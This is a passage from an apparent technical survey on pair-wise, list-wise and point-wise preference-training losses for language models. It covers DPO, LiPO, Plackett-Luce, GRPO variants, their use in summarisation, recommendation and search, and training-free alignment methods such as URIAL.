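The problem comes from using a single number per response, so training a larger network or collecting more comparisons doesn't solve it. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, contrast reward-based training with Nash learning from human feedback, which directly models the chance that one response beats another. It looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. For the three summaries, that policy would write each one a third of the time. Cai and Zheng also warn that if most users prefer one response, the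 resulting policy can give that response almost every time and ignore the minority.

### Does it matter which responses people compare?

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the data are unlimited, the choice of which responses people compare does not affect the best policy. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that for preferences in general, this choice can affect it. They mainly study IPO, whose ideal policy raises a response's probability according to its average chance of beating the responses in the data.

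For example, suppose summary A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. The table gives each summary's average chance of beating a summary drawn from the data, counting a comparison with itself as 50%.

| | All three equally common in the data | 90% A, 5% B and 5% C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 53.3% | 50.5% |
| B | 63.3% | 47.8% |
| C | 33.3% | 43.3% |

With equal sampling, IPO raises B the most, even though A beats B in a direct comparison, because B wins so heavily against C that it does better on average. When most of the data consist of A, IPO raises A the most.

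Chen and colleagues prove that no single way of sampling ranks the response that beats all others in first place for every set of preferences. But for any particular set that has such a response, some way of sampling does. IPO also gets the order right under any sampling if preferences never weaken with distance in the ranking. This means that if A ranks above B and B above C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley-Terry model always meets this condition, but the example violates it.

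The choice of responses has a larger effect when a policy generates its own training data over several rounds. Suppose that, in the example of the three readers, the policy mostly writes C. B usually beats C, so training makes B more likely. Most comparisons in the next round then involve B, which usually loses to A, and the round after that favours C. Chen and colleagues prove that training can keep oscillating in this way if the updates are large and most of the data come from the current policy. If the preferences have a clear order instead, the same process can make the policy collapse onto a few responses. Fresh samples let the policy learn from its current mistakes, but those mistakes also affect its next set of data. Mixing in responses from other sources and changing the reference model less between rounds can keep the process stable.

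### What near-duplicates do to a ranking

The Plackett-Luce model also assumes that the odds between two responses don't depend on what else is in the list. This can fail when the list contains near-duplicates. Suppose 60% of readers prefer A to C, and the list also includes C′, a slight rewording of C. Each reader ranks C and C′ either both below A or both above it, so 60% put A first and 40% put it last.

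No Plackett-Luce scores can produce this pattern, because the model treats C′ as a separate option with its own chance of winning. With odds of 1.5 to 1 for A against each of the other two, the model would rank A first 43% of the time, second 34% and last 23%, but in reality A never comes second.

The damage depends on the loss. The table shows the gap between the scores of A and C that best fits these readers' rankings:

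| Training data and loss | Best-fitting gap between A and C |
|---|---|
| A and C only | 0.41 |
| All three pairs from the list | 0.41 |
| Only the first pick from the list | 1.10 |
| The full Plackett-Luce ranking | 0.20 |

A loss that uses only the first pick, such as the one in *STAIF*, overstates how much better A is, because A wins 60% of the time against what look like two rivals. A loss that uses the full ranking understates the gap, because when A comes last, its last place counts as two separate defeats even though a single opinion caused both. Splitting the list into pairs gives the correct gap, because each pair still has the right winner 60% of the time.

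A list is likely to contain near-duplicates when all its responses come from one policy that has begun to repeat itself. GRPO doesn't assume anything about how people choose from a list, because it works from rewards instead. The scale of those rewards matters little if one scorer judges the whole group, because GRPO standardises rewards within each group.

### When two responses are equally good

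A point-wise method can handle ties because it can give two responses the same score. The usual pair-wise losses require a winner, so developers either remove ties or prevent them.

Bansal and colleagues let their judges answer "equal" and removed those comparisons before training a reward model. Of the GPT-3.5 labels they collected for training, 47% were "equal", partly because they asked about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the answer changed. People called 31% of pairs equal.

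Wang and colleagues instead made raters choose, to encourage them to look closely at small differences. Raters could say that one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, or that neither was valid. Averaging three people's answers still produced ties, because the average rounded to zero for 22% of the pairs. Wang and colleagues removed those pairs and the 10% on which raters disagreed most. Agreement among the remaining labels was much higher, as expected after removing the hardest cases.

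A reward model trained only on clear choices never learns to score two responses as equally good. Counting a tie as half a win for each response would make the logistic loss for that pair lowest when their scores are equal, so training would pull the scores together.

### Ratings and choices often disagree

If ratings and choices measured the same thing, a person's ratings of two responses would predict which one they choose. Bansal and colleagues tested this on responses from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model. They collected ratings and choices separately, converted each pair of ratings into a winner or a tie, and compared these outcomes with the choices.

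| | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that people's ratings and choices disagree about 60% of the time. Most of these disagreements involve a tie, and a seven-point scale produces many ties when most ratings are high. When neither format produced a tie, the two agreed 66% of the time. This is better than chance, but inferring winners from ratings would still give a pair-wise method the wrong winner in about a third of these cases.

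Some of the disagreement is noise. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choice with the majority choice of three others, giving half a point if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the human ratings and choices in the table the same way gives 63.1%. Changing the format therefore seems to cause about as much disagreement as changing the judge, although the two figures may not come from the same pairs.

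People also seem to look for different things in each format. In one example, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the responses separately marked the dense one down and said it didn't follow the instructions. Disagreements were more common when the two responses were close in quality.

The feedback format can also affect which method appears to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 sampled responses. When people compared these responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate was 33.9% for a randomly chosen response, 39.2% for the ratings model's picks and 45.1% for the choice model's. When people rated the responses instead, the ratings model gained 5.0 points over random choice and the choice model gained 4.3. This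 procedure doesn't change the policy's weights, which shows that training-free methods also depend on the labels used to train their scorer.

### Reward models trained on ratings and on choices

Most datasets contain only one type of label, so researchers can't tell whether a reward model is better because of the label type or because of better prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting both ratings and preferences for the same responses. Raters first scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and other qualities, then chose which of the two they preferred and said how strongly.

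The team trained several versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model should give the better of two responses the higher score.

| Training of the reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Predict the helpfulness rating | 93.0 |
| Predict the choice | 91.5 |
| Predict the choice, with a required gap that grows with the strength of preference | 91.5 |
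| Predict the choice, with the loss multiplied by the strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Predict the rating first, then the choice with the multiplied loss | 93.7 |

Ratings did better than plain choices, but most of the difference disappeared once the loss accounted for the strength of preference. Multiplying the loss by that strength has the same effect as showing the model a strong preference several times, and it doesn't require a fixed gap between the scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses all the information in the labels.

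Using both formats gave the best result, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Overall, the difference between the ratings predicted the preference much better than in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.90. One likely reason is that the same people rated and compared the responses in one sitting, so they could keep their answers consistent.

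### Converting one kind of label into another

Developers often convert labels because they have one type and their method needs another. To turn ratings into pairs, they treat the higher-rated response as the winner. This discards both the size of the difference and how good the responses were, so a pair of excellent responses looks the same as a pair of poor ones. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that pairs made from ratings were worse for training a Bradley-Terry reward model than pairs in which people had chosen the winner directly.

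Splitting a ranking of *K* responses into its *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs keeps the order, but can make the dataset look larger than it is. For example, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them.

At first, the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, becoming less accurate on new comparisons as it fitted the training data. Each response could contribute to as many as eight updates during that pass, so the model trained repeatedly on the same text. The pairs are also not all independent. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds no new information. Four responses form six pairs, which would have 64 possible outcomes if the choices were independent, but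 only 24 rankings are possible.

Ouyang and colleagues solved this by keeping all the pairs for a prompt in one batch element, the unit that the program processes together. The reward model scores each response once, and the program uses these scores for every pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}=-\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)$$

Dividing the loss by the number of pairs gives a prompt with nine responses the same weight as one with four. The change stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. It also saved computation, because the model reads each of the nine responses once instead of eight times. The reward model's loss is still pair-wise, although each update now uses a whole list.

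To convert pairs into list scores, a program can count how often each response wins, as Liu and colleagues did for their experiments with LiPO. These scores depend on the opponents, so a mediocre response can score highly by facing only poor ones. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which accounts for the strength of the opponents by finding the Plackett-Luce scores that most closely reproduce the pairwise probabilities. Both methods lose any circular preferences, so summaries A, B and C from the earlier example would get equal scores, as if the three readers had found them equally good.

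### Should training use the pairs or the full ranking?

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared two ways to estimate a reward from rankings. One maximises the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the full ranking. The other splits the ranking into pairs and uses the Bradley-Terry loss, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Zhu and colleagues assume that people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the text.

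Under these assumptions, both estimates approach the true reward as the data grow. Their error shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of ranked lists. With a lot of data, however, the estimate from full rankings varies less from one dataset to another, because splitting a ranking into pairs treats them as separate pieces of evidence and so uses the data less efficiently.

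This advantage depends on the Plackett-Luce model being correct. In the near-duplicates example, the pairs gave the right gap but the full ranking didn't, and more data would not have helped. Practical results are also mixed. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had an AI model rank images of a simulated robot's progress in lists of three, four or five. They trained one set of reward models on the full rankings and another on pairs from the same rankings, and found both approaches competitive. They also cite Lee, Yi and Oh, who found that splitting rankings into pairs can work better in practice. Results on robot images may not carry over to language models, but the comparison is useful because both methods used the same labels.

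Zhu and colleagues also show that a good estimate of the reward can lead to a bad policy. A policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward may pick one that rarely appears in the data and whose estimate is too high by chance. They construct cases in which such a policy falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Lowering the estimates for responses that the data cover poorly remedies this. In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the reference model serves a similar purpose.

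### How reliable is the whole order?

Labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If they agreed on each pair independently, two labellers would agree on all six pairs among four responses, and so rank them in the same order, only about 15% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because the pairs in a ranking are not independent. Even so, a model trained with a loss that depends on the full order will often learn from an order that another labeller would not have given.

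A model can predict pairs accurately and still handle full rankings poorly. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, events it gives a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. Thies and colleagues prove that a model calibrated for full rankings is also calibrated for shorter rankings of the same items, including pairs, but that the reverse isn't true. For the near-duplicates, for instance, a Plackett-Luce model with a gap of 0.41 predicts every pair correctly but gives A too small a chance of coming first. Thies and colleagues also found in experiments that Plackett-Luce models were often poorly calibrated for large sets of items.

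Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, change the loss to allow for wrong rankings. Errors can come from inconsistent raters, responses of nearly equal quality, or a reward model that produces the ranking. Their loss mixes the usual Plackett-Luce loss for the recorded ranking with the loss for the worst possible one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{recorded ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}$$

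The number ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the method allows for errors in the label. Eight responses have 40,320 possible rankings, but the program doesn't have to try them all, because Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking lists the responses from the lowest to the highest score under the current policy.

For the four Reddit summaries, the worst ranking is D, C, A, B, with a loss of 3.871, compared with 2.776 for the correct order. With a ρ of 0.1, the robust loss is 2.886. B's coefficient falls from +0.191 to +0.037 because the worst ranking puts B last. The extra term always opposes the policy's current order, so it most affects responses whose scores have already moved far apart.

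It also gives training a stopping point, which the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss lacks. With two responses and a ρ of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner a 90% chance, a margin of 2.2, and rises if the margin widens further.

Wu and colleagues report that the method performs about as well as the usual loss on clean labels and helps most when the top of the ranking contains severe errors. It also made longer lists more reliable when a reward model ranked new samples from the policy. But the method can't identify which labels are wrong. It treats every ranking as equally suspect, so a consistent bias among the raters would remain.

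### What the labels cost

Bansal and colleagues spent $150 on 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 on comparing 46,500 pairs, each in both orders. At these prices, rating five responses costs about 3 cents and comparing all ten pairs costs about 13 cents. Ranking several responses at once saves human labellers time but gets harder as the list grows, so some projects collect only the best few responses or broad groups such as good, acceptable and poor. An AI judge can rank a whole list in one query, but it may also struggle to tell similar responses apart.

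| Family | Label needed | Main assumption | What breaks it | Cost of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-wise | A score or a good-or-bad label for each response | A score means the same across prompts and raters | Strict and generous raters, or a fixed pass mark on scores that are comparable only within a prompt | One judgement per response |
| Pair-wise | A choice between two responses to the same prompt | One score per response explains all the choices | Circular preferences, and ties if raters have to choose | One judgement per pair, so the cost rises quickly if every pair in a list needs a label |
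| List-wise | A ranking, or scores for every response in the list | The whole order is reliable and, under Plackett-Luce, the odds between two responses don't depend on the others | Near-duplicates, close calls and disagreement between raters | One reading of the prompt per list, but more effort as the list grows |

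## Where do list-wise objectives help with summarisation and ranking?

List-wise training has a more obvious purpose in ranking than in summarisation. A recommender or search engine shows its user a ranked list, whereas a model that summarises a Reddit post shows one summary and uses the ranked list only during training. In both tasks, though, much of the reported gain comes from simpler changes, such as using more responses per prompt.

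### Seven losses on the same lists

Summarisation researchers trained models on ranked candidates before DPO existed. In 2022, BRIO had a model generate several summaries of an article and ranked them by their word overlap with a human-written summary. Its loss required a better candidate to have a higher average log-probability than a worse one, by a gap that grew with their distance in the ranking. RRHF and PRO followed in 2023, and RRHF dropped the gap. Each method used its own data and labels, so their results are weak evidence of which loss is best.

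Liu and colleagues removed this problem by training one model with seven losses on the same lists. They fine-tuned T5-large (770 million parameters) on 117,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They also trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 reward model on 93,000 human comparisons to predict which of two summaries people prefer. Its predictions matched the human choice in 73% of held-out comparisons. The fine-tuned T5-large generated eight summaries of each post, and the reward model compared every pair of them to produce the labels. The pair-wise losses used every pair in a list. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic.

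Two automatic judges compared the trained models' outputs with the reference responses. One was the reward model that had supplied the labels, and the other was PaLM 2, a Google model that was not used in the training.

| Loss | Family | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Point-wise | 49.4% | 39.9% | 22.0% |
| Cross-entropy | Point-wise | 64.1% | 49.3% | 25.7% |
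| Softmax with labels as targets | List-wise | 75.4% | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Hinge (SLiC) | Pair-wise | 87.2% | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| DPO on all pairs | Pair-wise | 88.5% | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| List-wise DPO | List-wise | 88.3% | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | List-wise | 90.6% | 68.3% | 47.9% |

When scored by the reward model, DPO beats the better point-wise loss by 24 points, and LiPO-λ beats DPO by two. A list-wise loss doesn't always improve on a pair-wise one. The softmax loss did much worse than both pair-wise losses, and list-wise DPO did no better than DPO on pairs.

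The reward model's scores are also generous, because a policy can learn to produce the kinds of output that particular model rates highly. Liu and colleagues also used its win rate to choose which checkpoint to keep from each run. When PaLM 2 judged the summaries, the best four losses were within 1.2 points of one another, each with a margin of error of about one point. LiPO-λ had a clearer lead over DPO on dialogue, at 3.1 points.

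### Why the point-wise losses did so badly

The point-wise losses in this experiment are regressions. The squared-error loss trains the implicit score to equal the label, which averages 0.5 in every list because whatever one summary gains in a comparison, the other loses. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.05, so an implicit score of 0.5 means a log-ratio of 10. The average summary would have to become about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model, which is impossible for typical responses.

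The cross-entropy loss instead treats the label as a probability and trains σ of the implicit score to match it. A label of 0.5 corresponds to a score of zero, which leaves the summary's probability unchanged. These targets are much closer to what a policy can achieve, which may explain why the loss did 15 points better than squared error.

Neither regression loss has a normalising term like those in DRO and QRPO, and neither works like PPO or KTO. The large gap between the point-wise and pair-wise rows therefore shows only that these two regressions are poor, not that point-wise training is poor in general.

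### What people preferred

Liu and colleagues also asked raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare summaries of the same post from three models, trained with LiPO-λ, DPO on pairs and list-wise DPO. Three raters judged each post, and the majority decided the winner. LiPO-λ won on 40% of posts, DPO on pairs on 19% and list-wise DPO on 16%, with no clear winner on the rest. On dialogue, LiPO-λ won 27% of comparisons and the other two won 20% each.

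The raters who compared the summaries also scored their quality from 1 to 5, and the averages were close: 3.80 for LiPO-λ, 3.67 for list-wise DPO and 3.63 for pair-wise DPO. LiPO-λ's lead in the comparisons looks larger because a slightly better summary can still win most of them.

The lead also shrank with a larger policy. When Liu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter policy, raters chose LiPO-λ 27% of the time, DPO on pairs 25% and list-wise DPO 19%. With PaLM 2 as the judge, their win rates were 83.8%, 82.4% and 82.0%, respectively. Using the larger policy raised DPO's win rate by 15 points, while switching from DPO to LiPO-λ at that size added 1.4. T5 is an old model family, so these results are weak evidence about how much the loss would matter for a current model.

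In all these experiments, a reward model ranked the training responses. To test human rankings, Liu and colleagues used about 2,600 prompts from OpenAssistant, each with three responses that people had ranked. LiPO-λ had a win rate of 27.1%, pair-wise DPO 25.5% and list-wise DPO 23.5%. The test set contained only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over pair-wise DPO is two or three prompts.

### More pairs or better weights?

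A list of eight summaries contains 28 pairs, so list-wise training can look better than training on single pairs simply because it gets more comparisons. Liu and colleagues varied the list size on the Reddit data and found that most losses, including DPO on pairs, improved when the lists had more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew. DPO gives every pair equal weight and seems to make less use of the additional pairs.

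Liu and colleagues also tested the two parts of LiPO-λ's weights, the gain and the discount. Holding either constant gave worse results on both datasets than using the full weights.

For dialogue, Zhou and colleagues trained two Qwen1.5 models from 2024 with many of the same losses. They included DPO on a single pair per prompt, which lets readers separate the effect of more pairs from the effect of the weights. GPT-4 compared the outputs with the dataset's preferred responses.

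| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 20.3% | 37.4% |
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 28.3% | 47.6% |
| DPO, all pairs from lists of eight | 33.9% | 56.2% |
| List-wise DPO | 35.7% | 55.1% |
| PRO | 28.4% | 37.6% |
| ListNet (softmax) | 26.8% | 42.7% |
| LiPO-λ | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| DRPO | 42.8% | 69.1% |

For the larger model, using all pairs rather than one added 8.6 points to DPO, and LiPO-λ's weights added another 6.8. For the smaller model, the weights added only 1.7 points, well within the margins of error. DRPO did best, but it also scores responses differently, so the loss may not explain all of its gain. PRO did no better than fine-tuning for the larger model, and ListNet did worse than single-pair DPO for both models. A developer who switched from DPO to PRO or ListNet would have generated and ranked eight responses per prompt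 for little or no benefit.

Zhou and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. LiPO-λ reached a length-corrected win rate of 25.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for DPO. This comparison doesn't include DPO on all pairs, so part of the ten-point lead may come from training on more pairs. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, the two methods scored almost the same, at 7.4 and 7.3.

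Training on more pairs doesn't always help. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) compared three ways to train on a ranked set of responses: using only the best and the worst, splitting the ranking into all its pairs, and fitting a model of ranked choices directly. Using all the pairs took much longer to train and gave the worst results. Label quality may explain the difference from LiPO, since the best and worst responses are the easiest pair to order correctly, while the full set includes many pairs of similar quality.

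*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) trained DPO on pairs and list-wise DPO for the same number of steps. List-wise DPO matched the correct order slightly better. In one comparison, the rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order, rose from 0.100 to 0.113. A ranked method with a different divergence penalty reached 0.149. Using an equal number of steps may favour methods that train on full rankings, because one ranking becomes several pairs and DPO on pairs may have got through fewer of the rankings. The correlation measures how well a model orders given responses, and the study of DPO's ranking accuracy showed that this can improve while the model's own responses get worse.

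### Current work on factual summaries

Recent work on summarisation uses both pairs and lists. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) combines several automatic measures of factual accuracy to label pairs of summaries, then trains with ordinary DPO. It uses DPO rather than reinforcement learning because DPO is simpler and needs no separate reward model.

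*TrueBrief* (2026) trains small models to write faithful summaries, using one good summary and several that contain invented facts. It treats the bad summaries as equally undesirable, so it changes the list-wise DPO loss to compare the good summary with them as a group. It also tries pairing the good summary with each bad one separately. For the Reddit post, summary D would belong to the bad group because it invents a girlfriend of three years. Ranking D against another summary that invented a swimming competition would not be useful, since the model should write neither.

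### When the order is the output

An extractive summariser copies passages from a document instead of writing new sentences, so it has to choose passages and put them in order. *LexLattice* (2026) scores every paragraph of a document and uses the Plackett-Luce likelihood to train the scores to reproduce a target sequence.

This likelihood depends only on differences between scores, so *LexLattice* adds a smaller point-wise loss for predicting whether each paragraph belongs in the summary. The list-wise loss determines the order, and the point-wise loss keeps the scores at a consistent level.

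Researchers usually judge a ranking by measures that emphasise its top. Recall at 10 is the share of relevant items that appear among the first ten. Discounted cumulative gain also depends on how high they appear. Suppose only one film in a list of 20 is relevant to the user. Moving it from second place to first raises the discounted cumulative gain by 0.37, while moving it from 20th to 19th raises it by only 0.004. A list-wise loss can therefore give the first improvement about 100 times as much weight as the second.

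### Recommending one item from many

Training lists are also easier to build for recommendation than for summarisation. Each additional summary in a list has to be generated and judged, whereas a recommender already has a record of what the user chose, and a program can draw any number of other items from the catalogue as the rejected ones. The user might have liked some of these items, so the labels contain errors.

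Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) used such data to train a Llama 2 model in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. The prompt contains the user's history and a set of candidates, and the model must write the title of the item the user chose next. Their method, Softmax-DPO, compares the chosen title with several random ones in a single Plackett-Luce pick. *STAIF* later used the same form of loss for instructions with many constraints.

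The test measured how often the first recommendation was correct, which suits a loss that ignores the order of the losers. Softmax-DPO scored 66.1% on books from Goodreads, 66.3% on music from LastFM and 52.6% on films from MovieLens. The best earlier recommender, LLaRA, scored 52.9%, 45.1% and 47.4%. LLaRA had no preference training, so these leads don't show what the list contributed. A smaller experiment does, by giving DPO the same losers as separate pairs:

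| Training | LastFM | MovieLens | Goodreads | Titles processed per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one loser | 63.4% | 49.5% | 63.8% | 2 |
| DPO, three losers as separate pairs | 64.1% | 49.5% | 66.3% | 6 |
| Softmax-DPO, three losers | 64.8% | 52.6% | 66.6% | 4 |

On Goodreads, nearly all the gain over DPO with one loser came from adding two more losers. On LastFM, the extra losers and the list-wise loss contributed about equally. The list-wise loss made a difference of more than one point only on MovieLens, and that result is fragile. All three MovieLens scores are multiples of 1/95, which suggests a test set of 95 cases and a lead of three correct answers. Part of the lead comes from formatting, since 94.7% of the model's answers were valid with separate pairs, compared with 98.9% with Softmax-DPO. Among valid answers, accuracy was 52.2% with separate pairs and 53.2% with Softmax-DPO.

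The more reliable advantage is reduced computation. With 15 losers, separate pairs require processing 30 titles, while Softmax-DPO requires only 16 because it processes the winning title once. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on LastFM kept improving up to 15 losers, the most they tried, so the saving reduces the computation needed for useful training. The best β was 1, much higher than the 0.05 or 0.1 used in many summarisation experiments. Lower values made the model lose some of what it had learned in fine-tuning, including how to write valid titles.

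*Listwise Preference Alignment Optimization for Tail Item Recommendation* (2025) proposes a method for recommending less popular items that is mostly pair-wise despite its name. It calculates the chance that the winner beats all the losers by multiplying its chances of beating each one, so the loss, the negative logarithm of this product, is a sum of ordinary pair-wise losses. Multiplying the chances treats the comparisons as independent, although they share the same winner. If four items have equal scores, this gives each a 12.5% chance of beating the other three, while the Plackett-Luce model gives each 25%.

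### Writing a whole ranked list

A conversational recommender may have to answer a user's request with a list of 20 films. A program can score the list by its discounted gain, and GRPO can use the score as the reward. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-GRPO*, object that this gives every film in a list the same advantage. An irrelevant film at the bottom gets credit for a good film at the top, even though the model wrote the good film first and the later one could not have influenced it.

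Rank-GRPO gives each position its own advantage by comparing the films that different lists put at that position. One of its two main versions rewards each film with the discounted gain from its position to the end of the list, because an early choice can affect later ones. The other rewards each film only for its own relevance.

Suppose the policy writes two lists of four films. The first list has relevant films in second and third place, for a discounted gain of 1.13. The second has a relevant film only in first place, for a gain of 1. The table gives the advantages for the first list, and those for the second have the opposite sign.

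| Position | First list | Second list | GRPO | Rank-GRPO, this position and later ones | Rank-GRPO, own film only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant | Relevant | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | Relevant | Irrelevant | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | Relevant | Irrelevant | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | +1 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO makes all four films in the first list more likely, including the two irrelevant ones, and makes the only good film in the second list less likely. The version that counts later positions stops rewarding the irrelevant film in fourth place, but still rewards the irrelevant film in first place for the good films after it. Only the version that treats each film separately gets all four positions right.

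Zhu and colleagues tested these methods on Reddit conversations asking for films. A film counted as relevant if the user had responded positively to it. Before reinforcement learning, the models were trained on lists generated by GPT-4o and adjusted to contain only films in the catalogue. This raised the share of their recommendations that were in the catalogue above 99%. The table shows normalised discounted gain for lists of 20 films on about 11,000 test conversations.

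| Training | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| GRPO | 0.095 | 0.110 | 0.117 |
| Rank-GRPO, this position and later ones | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.124 |
| Rank-GRPO, own film only | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.128 |

The better version of Rank-GRPO improved on GRPO by 5% to 14%. GRPO alone accounted for 64% to 83% of the total gain over fine-tuning, so most of the benefit came from using a ranking measure as the reward. The three-billion-parameter model's final score was also higher than that of GPT-4o, which scored 0.119 without any training on the task.

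The better version omits the discount from the ranking measure, because dividing by the standard deviation at each position would cancel it. Relevant films still moved towards the top of the list. During training, the relevance of films near the bottom rose and then fell, while at the top it kept rising. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a search system that first collects relevant items and then reorders them.

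Classifying methods by number of samples doesn't capture this improvement, because GRPO and Rank-GRPO both compare a group of responses to the same prompt. Each response is a whole list of 20 films, and the two methods differ in how they divide the credit within it.

### Reordering search results

Search engines often find candidate documents with a fast method and reorder them with a slower model. A large language model can reorder them by comparing two at a time, but 100 documents form 4,950 pairs. *Harnessing Pairwise Ranking Prompting Through Sample-Efficient Ranking Distillation* (2025) therefore uses PaLM 2's judgements to train smaller models.

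On four sets of web searches, PaLM 2 had an average normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results of 73.7 out of 100 when it rated documents separately and 76.2 when it compared pairs. The gap was much larger for the small models. A Gemma model trained point-wise scored 61.6, and one trained on pairs scored 75.1. The experiment did not include list-wise training, so it doesn't show whether training on the full order would improve the scores further.

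*SumRank* (2026) summarises long documents before ranking them for search, because reading the full text takes a ranking model a lot of compute. A three-billion-parameter model writes the summaries, and the ranking model uses them to order the documents. After supervised fine-tuning, GRPO trains the summariser to write summaries that improve the ranking. Leaving out GRPO lowered the ranking score from 56.8 to 54.9, and leaving out the supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 55.9. The trained model also outperformed a seven-billion-parameter summariser without this training.

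The value of a summary in *SumRank* depends on the summaries of the other documents, because the ranking model compares them all. The training program generates these other summaries in advance and keeps them fixed. Updating them after each pass through the data lowered the score, which the paper attributes to losing a stable basis for comparison.

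## How can a model be aligned without changing its weights?

Sometimes a developer can't train a model further, because its owner offers it only as an online service or because training would cost too much. The developer can still change what users see by adding instructions to the prompt, changing how the program picks each token, or sampling several responses and showing only the best. Gao and colleagues call such methods training-free alignment because the language model's own weights stay fixed.

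Training-free methods do not train the main model, but many of them train a second model to help it, such as one that rewrites prompts, corrects finished responses or scores them. Best-of-N sampling, for example, usually relies on a reward model trained on the same kind of human comparisons that RLHF uses. The second model can be smaller than the main model and may work with several main models, but someone still has to collect its training data.

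Although these methods have no gradient coefficient, best-of-N still compares N responses to the same prompt, much as GRPO compares a group. But best-of-N uses the comparison only to pick one response, not to improve later ones as GRPO does. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts training-free methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into text.

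### Examples in the prompt

A base model, which has had only pre-training, often fails to answer a question and may instead repeat it or add more questions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, investigated how much fine-tuning and RLHF change such a model. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 instructions, always picking the most probable token. At each position, they gave the text so far to the base version and checked how it ranked the token the chat version had picked.

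The token picked by the aligned model was also the base model's most probable token 77.7% of the time and among its three most probable 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the two models differed more near the start of a response. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's knowledge comes from pre-training and that alignment mainly teaches it the style of an assistant.

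The figures overstate how similar the two models are, because the base model always continues text the chat model has already written. On its own, it might never have started such an answer. A single token can also matter a lot, since a response that opens with "sorry" will probably end as a refusal.

If alignment mostly changes style, a few examples of that style might be enough. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, puts a system prompt (general instructions to the assistant) and three questions with example answers before each user's question. The answers open by engaging with the question, list points in detail and end with a short summary. In one example, a user asks for ways to torture a friend, and the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better. The prompt has 1,011 tokens and never changes, so a program can process it once and store the result.

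GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored their safety. The table shows the averages.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with a simple template | 2.90 | – | 3.33 |
| Base model with plain examples | 3.18 | – | – |
| Base model with examples retrieved for each question | 3.72 | – | – |
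| Base model with URIAL | 4.33 | 4.63 | 4.74 |
| Official fine-tuned version | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

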